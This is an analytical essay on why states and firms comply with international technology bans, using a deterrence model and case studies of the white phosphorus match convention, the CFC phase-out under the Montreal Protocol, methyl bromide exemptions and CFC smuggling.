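# How private profitability shapes compliance with international technology prohibitions

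## What does it mean to comply with a technology ban, and what makes breaking one pay?

A technology prohibition is an international agreement that bans or tightly limits making, using or trading a technology, or a profitable activity such as whaling. Governments have signed such agreements on chemical and biological weapons, white phosphorus in matches, and many other profitable or militarily useful things. Some of these bans held. States or firms secretly broke others, and some agreements lost members once the banned thing became more valuable. These cases are relevant to a newer idea, an agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

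A state that joins an agreement and takes on its obligations is called a party to it. Governments seldom make matches or solvents themselves, so a party has to turn its promise to other states into rules for its own firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires each party to pass the laws needed to restrict toxic chemicals to peaceful uses and to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW, which oversees the convention. Compliance can therefore fail at either level. A government may try to keep its promise but be unable to control a factory, or it may be able to control the factory but not want to.

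Firms and states also have different temptations to break a ban. Private gain is the profit a firm or person makes from the banned activity, as when a company goes on selling a banned solvent. Strategic gain is the military or political advantage a state expects from the activity. A government that hides a stock of nerve agent wants strategic gain and may well lose money on it. A substitute, meaning a lawful product or method that replaces the banned one, can fully restore a firm's lost profit. It is less clear that anything can restore a state's lost lead over a rival, since a lawful weapon gives no lead if the rival can buy it too.

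Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, concluded from a set of environmental cases that regulation works best when it tangibly benefits the firms it regulates. They call such situations Stiglerian, after the economist George Stigler. The firms lobby for the rules and profit from them, the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, and the rules tend to last.

### Compliance, effectiveness and the ways a ban fails

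Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is how much the agreement changed behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives examples of one without the other. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so reported compliance was nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states met many environmental commitments by accident, because output had fallen and pollution with it. Most drivers exceed speed limits, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would on an unrestricted road.

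So a count of violations is a poor measure of how well a ban works. It also misses the ways a ban can fail without anyone breaking the law.

A state can stay out of a ban, and production may then move to its territory. If a state joins, its firms can still carry on in secret, with the government unaware or ignoring it. The state itself can also cheat. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped the size of warships, and *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) collects evidence that Japan's cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Parties can also stretch an exemption, which is a use of the banned technology that the agreement still allows. The same treaty let parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the United States converted two into carriers of nearly 36,000 tons.

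A state can also exit a ban by withdrawing lawfully. The economist Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a state that gives proper notice and leaves has nothing left to comply with. "Defection" covers both secret violation and exit, since the state abandons the agreement's restraint in both cases.

### When breaking a ban pays

A firm or state already under a ban would get a payoff B from the banned activity and A from its best lawful alternative. Inspectors catch a violation with probability p, and the violator then suffers a loss L from fines, sanctions or a ruined reputation. The firm or state may also receive a side payment S, in money, goods, technology or access, for accepting or complying with the ban. The payers withdraw S if inspectors catch a violation.

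An actor that complies gets A + S. One that breaks the ban gets B for certain, keeps S only if nobody notices, and loses L if somebody does, which comes to B + (1 − p)S − pL on average. Subtract one from the other and breaking the ban pays when

B − A > p(L + S).

The left side of the formula is the temptation, and the right side is the expected loss from getting caught. This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity, which is the A in the formula. A is easy to overlook, but a person who can earn as much lawfully isn't tempted even when B is huge.

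Suppose B = 100, A = 70 and L = 50, with no side payment. The temptation is 30 and the loss if caught is 50, so inspectors deter a violation only if their chance of catching it exceeds 0.6. The table shows the effects of a better substitute that raises A to 90, a side payment of 50, and both together.

| Case | A | S | Temptation (B − A) | Loss if caught (L + S) | Detection chance must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
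| Starting point | 70 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Better substitute | 90 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Payment | 70 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Both | 90 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

A substitute and a payment can both make up for weaker inspection, but the payment works only if there is some chance of detection, and it must grow as that chance falls. If p is zero, the right-hand side is zero however large S is, so the violator can keep the payment and continue the banned activity. If p is 0.1 and A is still 70, the payment has to reach 250 before it deters. At 0.02 it has to reach 1,450, more than fourteen times what the banned activity earns. A substitute removes the temptation once A reaches 100, even without inspection.

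The most important assumption here is that the violator keeps B even if caught. Becker's offender also keeps the income from the offence, and conviction only subtracts a punishment from it. This assumption fits a firm that has already sold its illegal stock, but it fits a half-built weapons plant badly, because discovery may stop the project before it delivers any benefit. If detection wipes out B, the condition becomes B − A > p(B + L + S), and the detection chance needed to deter a violation at the starting point falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

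The timing of an inspection can therefore matter as much as whether it happens. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this formally with a "critical time", the longest interval within which inspectors must detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its aim. In such a case, p has to mean the chance of catching a violation in time. Nor is p fixed, because it depends on how the violator behaves. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, treat inspection as a two-player game because a violator chooses its illegal action strategically, and a sensible violator will cheat where it expects the inspectors not to look.

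The formula also supposes that everyone is indifferent to risk, so that only the product of p and the loss counts. Becker drew an odd conclusion from this. If offenders really were indifferent, society could save money by catching almost nobody and punishing those few ferociously. (Becker also noted the common belief among people with judicial experience that certainty of conviction deters more than severity. In the model that would mean offenders like risk. Whether governments or chemical companies do is anyone's guess.)

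Treaties cannot easily take Becker's cheap route of ferocious punishment, because somebody has to be willing to inflict it, and more ambitious agreements need more of it. Downs and colleagues model two states that start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. A 5 percent cut survives if a state that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut deeper than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty as the cuts deepen. The numbers are specific to this example, but the same logic applies to bans. A stricter ban usually means a bigger B − A, and the punishment must be at least as large.

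### Why a state would join at all

Even good inspectors have no effect on a state that never signs. Such a state compares joining and complying, which brings A + S, with staying out, which brings B − T, where T is the loss that the parties impose on outsiders. T may come from a rule that parties may not trade the controlled goods with non-parties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers CFCs and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, has such a rule. A state therefore has reason to join and comply when S + T is at least as large as B − A.

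The chance of detection does not affect whether a state joins, because everyone can see who has signed. In the starting case, with neither payment nor trade restriction, the state stays out however good the inspectors are. A payment of 50 exceeds the gap of 30, so the state joins. But the payment does not guarantee compliance. Unless the chance of detection exceeds 0.3, the state will join, take the money and cheat.

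This leaves out that states also care about what other states will do. A government may accept a loss to itself if signing keeps all the others in the agreement. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) examines when that motive is strong enough and reaches a discouraging conclusion.

In the model, each of N countries either cooperates or defects. A defector gains b for every country that cooperates. A cooperator loses c and gains d for every cooperator, itself included. The values of b, c and d are such that each country does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. A treaty is self-enforcing if no country gains by staying out and no party gains by breaking it. Barrett also requires that the remaining parties want to carry out the punishment when a country defects, since nothing stops them from meeting again and agreeing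 to drop it.

That demand largely determines whether full cooperation can hold. Suppose there are 150 countries, with b = d = 1 and c = 149. If all cooperate, each gets 1. If one leaves, the other 149 get nothing whether they carry on or give up, so their threat to give up is believable and the country considering leaving stays. Now suppose b = d = 3 and c = 4. Full cooperation gives each country 446. If one leaves, the others still get 443 each by carrying on, so their threat to give up is not believable. The country that leaves therefore gets 447, one more than it would get by staying. When b = d, Barrett's condition for full cooperation is that N must not exceed (c + d)/d, which in this second case allows only two countries.

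A treaty of this kind can thus keep nearly every country in only when they gain little from it. Barrett admits that the model treats all countries as identical, and it concerns goods that everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed. A weapons ban between two rivals is a different case. Still, the model explains why negotiators use trade restrictions, which add a punishment that does not require the parties to undermine their own agreement. Barrett thinks such restrictions are credible mainly when the parties fear that production will otherwise shift to countries outside the treaty, because the restrictions then protect what the parties have achieved.

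Barrett is less enthusiastic about side payments. They can make joining attractive to poor countries, but something must then keep the rich countries paying. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must also agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and that the prospect of a long-lasting agreement helps enforcement but gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms.

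One of Barrett's results is that, if all parties can see what the others do, a treaty that can deter leaving can also deter cheating, because the worst a party can do is behave as if it had left. Compliance then needs no separate enforcement. But a party that hides its violation keeps its side payment and escapes the trade restriction, because the others don't know there is anything to punish. Where violations are easy to hide, a ban therefore has to meet the condition for complying as well as the one for joining.

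### What the cases have to decide between

The model suggests three explanations of compliance, and each implies a different pattern in the historical record. If profitable substitutes explain compliance, by raising A, then bans should hold with hardly any inspection where the lawful product pays nearly as well, and should weaken where it costs more or works less well. If verification explains it, meaning measurement, inspection or reporting that lets others check compliance, then the same people should behave differently once inspectors arrive. If side payments explain it, they should bring in states that had refused to join, but keep them compliant only where someone can measure what they do.

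Trade penalties are an alternative explanation to all of these. They raise the cost of staying out and, if parties also apply them to members that cheat, the cost of getting caught. A ban may therefore hold because of trade penalties while observers credit the substitute or the fund for poor countries.

The other rival explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the banned technology may never have been worth much to most of those who gave it up. Raustiala observes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty only requires many states to continue not developing nuclear weapons, and Downs and colleagues suspect that states mostly sign agreements they would find easy to keep. A low B and a high A produce the same small temptation, so the compliance record alone can't distinguish them. That requires evidence from before the ban about what the activity earned and whether a substitute was already for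 sale when the firms and governments stopped objecting.

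## Why did manufacturers accept bans on CFCs and white phosphorus matches?

White phosphorus matches and CFCs are useful test cases because evidence from before each ban shows what the product earned and what could replace it. Private firms made both for profit, and no state expected a military advantage from either. In both cases the leading manufacturer came to support banning a product it sold. Each had a replacement to sell, but it cost more, and few customers would buy it while the old product was available. The replacement was therefore a good business only if the ban took effect and applied to every manufacturer.

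### The match convention of 1906

White phosphorus matches would strike on any rough surface, but the phosphorus gave match workers a disease of the jawbone, phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw". The usual theory was that the fumes got in through decayed teeth. The gums swelled, the teeth loosened and the bone slowly died. Surgeons sometimes had to remove an entire jaw, and some patients died. Before resorting to a ban, European governments capped the amount of phosphorus at 10 percent, regulated workroom size and ventilation, ordered dental inspections and made firms supply mouthwash (Ward, 1926, *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*), but workers still got the disease.

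A harmless replacement for white phosphorus was in use years before the treaty. France ran its match industry as a state monopoly, so the government that collected the profits also compensated sick workers. Its experts found that phosphorus sesquisulphide made a match that would strike anywhere without poisoning anyone, and France banned white phosphorus in 1897. Private manufacturers had less reason to switch quickly. One American company sold the new match in the early 1900s but dropped it because customers who had never heard of the disease didn't ask for it and it cost slightly more, less than 5 percent by the company president's estimate.

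A 5 percent increase in production costs was enough to stop a firm from giving up white phosphorus on its own. Suppose a case of matches costs 100 to make with white phosphorus and 105 without. A firm that switches alone must absorb the extra 5 or charge more than its rivals. If the law makes every firm switch, they can all raise their prices without losing customers to each other. The payoff from the lawful alternative, A, therefore depends on whether the ban binds the firm's rivals too. It also depends on imports, since a foreign factory that still made white phosphorus matches could undercut all the domestic firms.

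Seven European states signed a convention at Berne in September 1906 that required each party to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches on its territory. *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (UK Treaty Series, 1909) contains the text. The import ban covered matches from any country, so a factory that broke the ban in one member state could not lawfully sell its matches in another. The convention had no inspectors of its own, and governments only had to send each other their laws and their reports on how they applied them. After the first five years, a party could leave by giving a year's notice.

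The United States never signed the convention against white phosphorus matches. Moss (1994) explains in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* that nearly everyone involved wanted white phosphorus gone, but no American state wanted to act first, for fear of driving its match factories to other states. Moss calls this "degenerative competition", more commonly known as a "race to the bottom". A national ban, which the convention required, would have solved the problem, but Congress lacked the power to regulate economic activity within a state, although it did have the power to tax.

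The American Association for Labor Legislation, founded by academic economists, drafted a bill to tax white phosphorus matches, and Congress passed a version of it in 1912. The tax was 2 cents per hundred matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches sold for about 5 cents, so the tax on each box was 10 to 20 cents. The law also banned imports of these matches from July 1913 and exports a year later. It provided some verification by requiring manufacturers to register, file inventories, keep books and pay the tax by stamp, according to *White Phosphorus Matches*, a chapter in a compilation of US tax law. The summary of *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996), a short history of the disease, credits the tax with ending production, with help from the safe alternative.

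The Diamond Match Company held the US patent on the substitute, sesquisulphide matches, so a ban would have given it control over the only strike-anywhere match its rivals could profitably sell. Diamond offered them licences in 1910. When a congressional committee asked why they had accepted, the rivals' representative answered, "Through fear of impending legislation." Diamond revised the terms and then handed the patent to trustees. The trustees asked President Taft to call on the company to give it up, and early in 1911 the Commissioner of Patents cancelled it. Ward wrote that Diamond had "generously" let other firms use the patent. But in the letters that Moss cites, Henry Farnam, one of the association's leaders, recalled that Diamond began to cooperate only after the association had documented cases among its workers that the company had denied.

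In the United States, at least, the ban seems to have held. The new cases of phossy jaw that Ward investigated in 1925 came from plants that made fireworks or prepared phosphorus, which the match law didn't cover. In Britain, the chief medical inspector of factories reported in 1918 that the disease had come back among workers preparing phosphorus. The convention left any check on match factories to each party's own government.

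Countries were also slow to join, given how cheap the reform was. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* dates Canada's accession to 1914, Belgium's to 1922, China's to 1923 and those of Argentina and Chile to 1936. Accession dates are only a rough guide to behaviour, though. The United States ended production without joining, and Ward reports that Argentina had adopted the treaty's terms by the mid-1920s.

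### DuPont changes its mind

CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons, are stable, nontoxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

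The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required richer countries to first freeze CFCs, then cut them by 50 percent by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the cut with a complete ban and added more chemicals. Poorer countries had no limits at first, and the 1990 amendment created the Multilateral Fund to help with their costs. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

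The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, reconstruct its strategy, partly with the help of DuPont officials. In the mid-1970s the company had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. But CFCs were a small part of its business, so it had far less to lose than a firm that made nothing else. In 1986 they brought in 2.2 percent of DuPont's revenue and employed 0.9 percent of its staff, according to figures that Dugoua cites.

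DuPont first responded to the ozone theory by urging Congress to wait two or three years for the results of academic research, which it was helping to pay for. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. Consumers didn't wait for the results, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government then banned most CFC aerosols.

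Most European governments did not follow the United States, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market. The US industry then had too many factories. Inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its big customers large discounts. The company learned that a rule for American firms alone was worse than a rule for everyone, much as the match companies had found with state laws.

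In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped to organise a trade association to fight the plan. The pressure disappeared because new scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont then stopped funding its research on alternatives. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

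British scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled how growing CFC production would affect the ozone layer and found significant losses in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. One of the two, Joe Steed, also expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted first. That September DuPont endorsed international limits. It backed the 50 percent cut at Montreal the next year, but maintained that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

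By then the company had good commercial reasons to switch. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the cost of the two main CFCs. Making them took difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large firms could compete. Buyers could bear the price because the gas was a small part of the cost of what they were buying. If the gas accounts for 1 percent of a refrigerator's cost, a tenfold increase in its price adds only 9 percent to the total.

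CFC substitutes would not sell while customers could still get cheap CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that governments had to create the market for substitutes. Even a freeze on CFCs helped, because customers with growing businesses would not keep using a chemical that might run short.

CFCs had been in commercial use since 1928, so any patent on the basic compounds would have expired long before 1986. This casts doubt on some observers' suggestion that DuPont supported the ban because its CFC patents were running out. Company officials also denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe, though they had an obvious interest in doing so. Trade secrets and patents on how to make the substitutes were a more plausible source of advantage, and the governments that negotiated the 1990 amendment protected that advantage by rejecting compulsory licensing.

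The new business was also less lucrative than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, so they bought no substitute. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and limited HCFCs, one family of replacements, because they still did some damage to ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe don't report what DuPont finally earned. They argue from the profit it expected in 1986, which is the relevant measure for explaining why it stopped objecting.

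### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives to CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol was largely in their interest. But Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, claimed that the treaty pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years before. If Sunstein is right, such a treaty works only when the technical problem is nearly solved.

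The answer depends partly on what counts as a substitute. A pump could replace the CFC propellant in spray cans, and chemists knew which kinds of compounds might replace CFCs in refrigeration. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which was already in large-scale production. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Chemists had known compounds of this kind since the 1930s, but they lacked equipment that would run on them, cheap ways to make most of them in bulk, and evidence that they were safe.

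Dugoua tested whether the treaty set off that work. She took 14 candidate substitutes and counted how many US patents and scientific articles mentioned each one every year. For comparison she used hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From these she picked the 28 whose patent or article counts had moved most like those of the substitutes before 1987. The estimate, known as a difference-in-differences, is

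(substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

The second bracket removes whatever was happening to chemical research in general.

On this measure, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4 a year. Articles rose by about 13 a year per substitute, from an average of 2.2. The increase in patents becomes statistically significant in 1989.

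Twenty-one patents a year for each of 14 molecules makes 294, but that total counts some patents more than once because about 40 percent of them mention more than one substitute. Dugoua therefore ran a second test that counted each patent once. She compared the substitutes with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other molecules that had tracked them closely before the treaty, and found 84 extra patents a year afterwards, an increase of 135 percent. Double counting explains only part of the difference between the two estimates. The 3,270 patents in her data appear 5,999 times when counted molecule by molecule, and correcting for that would reduce 294 to about 160. The smaller estimate, which is still large, is safer to quote.

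Dugoua also checked whether firms had finished the research earlier and hidden it. European producers suspected DuPont of something like this in 1986. Firms with hidden research should have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty was signed, before a rival could. Instead, monthly patent counts climbed gradually, and 87 percent of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. However, within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its American competitor Allied applied for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start.

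The study cannot separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other events involving CFCs at about the same time. As Dugoua says, the estimate includes the effects of later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. It also includes the effects of the ozone hole and the 1988 panel report, because neither had any bearing on benzene. She tries to rule out consumer pressure by looking at six substitutes that consumers never encountered, in uses such as industrial chillers, and finds that patents on almost all of them rose sharply too. This is decent evidence against consumer pressure, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the ozone hole made firms expect regulation with or without a treaty, since regulation would have covered industrial chillers as well.

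Timing is a problem too. Dugoua cites research in which patents on energy-saving technology followed a change in energy prices by 3.7 years on average, though she points out that some inventions take only months. With a 3.7-year lag, patents from 1989 and 1990 would reflect work begun in 1985 or 1986, before the treaty, when DuPont was already turning towards substitutes. Also, 12 of her 14 molecules come from a December 1988 report on promising candidates, and a list drawn up after the treaty may favour the molecules that firms had just started working on.

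Sunstein's version therefore looks too strong. Usable substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration mostly came after governments had made it clear that CFCs would be phased out, though the threat of regulation in the year or two before the Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987 may explain some of the effect that Dugoua attributes to the signing.

Her result offers a way around Barrett's conclusion that treaties attract wide membership only when they achieve little. Barrett used Montreal as an example of cheap cooperation, and a 1987 EPA study found that the benefits to the United States, mostly in cancers avoided, far outweighed the costs to industry. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 target was modest but argues that it led firms to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and let governments agree in 1990 to a ban they had failed to negotiate in 1987. In one of Barrett's examples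 above, cooperating costs a country 4 and its own contribution brings it back only 3, so no country would act alone. If early cuts lead to inventions that bring the cost below 3, each country gains by cooperating whatever the others do.

### Trade restrictions and the countries with nothing to sell

DuPont's profits can't explain why countries without a chemical industry joined the CFC ban. The substitutes were hard to make, so countries that imported refrigerants would pay more for them, and small producers in poorer countries stood to lose their business.

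The protocol gave such countries another reason to join. Parties could not trade CFCs with non-parties, and they threatened to extend the ban to products made with CFCs. A non-party with no CFC plant might lose its supply, and one that exported refrigerators or electronics might lose its customers. According to Dugoua, Barrett argued in 1999 that these measures solved the treaty's enforcement problem, and the economist Ulrich Wagner later credited them with bringing in almost every country. On this account, the substitute made the treaty acceptable to a handful of producers, while other countries joined mainly to avoid the trade restrictions.

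The explanations based on substitutes and on trade rules overlap. A substitute that costs several times as much as the original needs protection from producers outside the treaty who still sell the original, and the trade rules provided it. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended on an assurance that the terms would not give its European rivals an advantage. Dugoua thinks firms invested in research because the trade rules made the treaty credible.

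DuPont supported international limits a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, so the protocol's trade penalties on non-parties are a poor explanation for the company's change of position. The best test of whether those penalties influenced governments would compare countries that had no substitute to sell but differed in how much they depended on trade in CFCs and products made with them. If the penalties mattered, the more dependent countries should have joined sooner. Rich countries ratified too close together for this comparison, all between April and December 1988. A test using poorer countries would have to account for the funding available from 1990.

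Compliance can also be compared across cases where the trade rules were the same but the substitutes differed. The protocol came to cover the pesticide methyl bromide, which was harder to replace, and some factories later made CFC-11 illegally. If parties and firms complied less where the substitute was worse, the trade rules can't fully explain compliance.

The match convention, which had weaker trade measures, allows a rough comparison with the Montreal Protocol. The substitute for poisonous matches cost under 5 percent more, and the convention's only trade measure was to keep poisonous matches out of the parties' markets. A country outside the convention could go on making them for its own people and for other outsiders without penalty, and some countries took thirty years to join. The Montreal Protocol required a more expensive change and penalised outsiders more heavily, yet nearly every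 country in the world joined. This supports the trade explanation for joining, but the two treaties are eighty years apart and only the Montreal Protocol had a fund.

### How much was due to science and public alarm?

The people involved tended to give a simpler account. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme, spoke of a new era of environmental statesmanship. DuPont maintained that it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect on the company during the week of its 1988 decision.

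That may be true of that week, because DuPont had worked out the finances two years earlier. "Following the science" also doesn't fit the order of events very well. DuPont endorsed limits in September 1986, when scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused the ozone hole. The strong evidence for chlorine came just after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

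Profit doesn't explain when manufacturers accepted the bans. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont had known of possible substitutes for about as long, but in the early 1980s those conditions led it to stop researching them. By 1986, a hole in the ozone layer had frightened the public and made American regulation look likely. Luck also helped. Dugoua recounts Benedick's story that Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the treaty. A safe alternative to white phosphorus matches had likewise been on sale in France for more than a decade before American firms accepted a ban. If Farnam is right, Diamond acted because of publicity about the damage to its own workers' jaws.

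Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the protocol needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together, which is hard to dispute but also hard to test with a single treaty. The 1970s offer a slightly better test, because the same scare applied to CFCs in both sprays and refrigerators. Sprays had cheap alternatives, and the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries all banned CFC aerosols within four years of Molina and Rowland's paper, without any treaty. Refrigerators had no cheap alternative, and the EPA's attempt to extend the limits to them in 1980 failed, although the public had also lost interest by then.

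## What happened when the substitute was dearer or worse?

The Montreal Protocol used the same trade rules and fund for the pesticide methyl bromide as for CFCs. But the companies that made methyl bromide had no replacement to sell, and the farmers who bought it expected to lose money by giving it up.

### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills fungi, weeds, insects and worms in one treatment. Strawberry and tomato growers inject it about two feet into the soil before planting and cover the field with plastic. Even so, 50 to 95 percent of it ends up in the atmosphere, according to the EPA's user guide *Methyl Bromide*. Some alternatives have a narrower range, such as steam, which works only against certain pests and in certain soils.

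Governments added methyl bromide to the protocol in 1992. In 1997 they agreed that richer countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005 and poorer ones by 2015. American law had set an earlier date, 2001, but in 1998 Congress forbade the EPA to end production before 2005. In *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, Gareau (2010) suggests that the 2001 date would have given European growers an advantage.

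The 1997 agreement let a government request an exemption for a "critical" use if it found that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The test for CFCs was stricter. An exempted use had to be "critical for health, safety or the functioning of society", which could cover asthma inhalers but not strawberry growing.

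American growers applied to the EPA, which consulted the Department of Agriculture and then chose the uses that qualified. The State Department sent the request to the protocol's secretariat, a committee of experts reviewed it, and the parties decided how much to allow. Each round took three years.

For 2005, the first year of the ban, the parties allowed the United States 9,553 tonnes of methyl bromide, or 37 percent of what it had consumed in 1991. The limit in the two years before the ban had been 30 percent, about 7,660 tonnes. American companies made or imported 7,613 tonnes for exempted uses in 2005, so the ban hardly changed the supply that year. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2022 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2022), a report by the protocol's technical advisers, gives these figures and the later exemptions.

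| Year | US exemption (tonnes) | All richer countries (tonnes) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 16,050 | 60% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 9,161 | 74% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 5,255 | 81% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 2,343 | 88% |
| 2013 | 562 | 611 | 92% |
| 2016 | 235 | 270 | 87% |
| 2017 | 0 | 35 | 0% |

The exemptions understate how much methyl bromide Americans could use, because companies also held 12,994 tonnes of old stock at the end of 2004. The parties had agreed to permit new production only where existing stocks were insufficient. The EPA said it could not force private distributors to sell their stock to the growers who had exemptions. By the end of 2014, only 158 tonnes of the old stock remained.

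Gareau, writing when California strawberries still had the largest exemption in the world, argues that the CFC phase-out succeeded because large producers profited from it, and that phasing out methyl bromide offered no such profit. Methyl bromide producers sat on the expert committee from the start and had no reason to find that alternatives worked. The committee nevertheless reported in 2003 that growers had viable alternatives for every use on strawberries and tomatoes. The United States relied instead on site-specific studies and on an estimate of market disruption that economists at the University of California, Davis, produced with partial funding from the California Strawberry Commission.

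Other economists found that the phase-out would benefit society as a whole. Both findings could be right, since one measured the total benefit and the other the growers' loss. But the growers did the lobbying, and they feared losing sales to China and Europe. Gareau thinks labour and land costs mattered more to that competition than methyl bromide did. At the parties' 2003 meeting, the American delegation warned that refusing its request "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements. Gareau calls this a threat to withdraw from the protocol. The wording is vaguer than that, but the other parties had reason to worry.

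Gareau's pessimism about the phase-out now looks excessive. The EPA's rule for 2016, in the Federal Register (2015), gave California strawberry growers their last exemption so that they could finish moving to another fumigant, chloropicrin. The American government had sought exemptions for seventeen industries for 2006 but for only one, makers of dry-cured ham, for 2017, and the parties approved nothing for that year. The EPA had also turned down an application from golf course superintendents.

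The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had sued the EPA over the exemptions. In *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, it welcomed the end of the large ones and pointed out that growers in Europe, Australia and elsewhere had cut their use quickly. The European Community's exemption fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2009. TEAP reports that by the end of 2020 countries had phased out over 99 percent of the uses that the ban covers, if their own figures are accurate. The ban doesn't cover fumigation to keep pests from crossing borders.

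Poorer countries had replaced 91.5 percent of their controlled uses by their 2015 deadline, largely through projects paid for by the protocol's fund and other donors. That was a better record than the United States had in 2005, though the poorer countries had ten more years to learn from other countries' experiments.

The United States complied with the protocol throughout, because everything its growers used under an exemption was lawful. The lack of a good substitute delayed the American phase-out by about twelve years. It is hard to tell how much of that delay growers needed, because a grower with an exemption has a strong incentive to describe the alternatives as unworkable.

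### Smuggled CFCs

Richer countries stopped making CFCs for most domestic uses by 1996, when many people there still owned cars with CFC air conditioners. An owner whose air conditioner ran low could legally refill it with old or recycled CFCs, which were getting scarcer, or pay $200 to $800 to convert it to another gas. A garage with smuggled CFCs could charge much less than the price of a conversion and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000), the source of these figures, attributes the black market mainly to taxes and the cost of converting old equipment.

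The American tax on CFCs began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 by 1995, with lower rates for chemicals that did less damage to ozone. By the mid-1990s, the tax had tripled the price of many of these chemicals. It helped the substitutes, but it also helped smugglers, who in 1995 avoided $535 in tax on every 100 pounds of CFC-11.

Smugglers could get CFCs because the ban did not start everywhere at once. Poorer countries could keep making them until 2010, and factories in richer countries could still make limited amounts for export. Russia received extra time, and investigators traced much of the illegal supply to its factories. CFCs were also cheap in Mexico and taxed less in Canada.

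The remaining legal trade made smuggling hard to detect. Newly made CFCs are difficult to tell from recycled ones, which were legal to use, so a smuggler could label new CFCs as recycled. Smugglers also declared that shipments were only passing through the United States, which exempted them from the tax, and then sold them there.

Estimates of the scale of CFC smuggling are rough. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics among smuggled goods by value. The industry estimated that up to 20 percent of CFCs in use came from the black market, but it was losing sales to smugglers and may have exaggerated.

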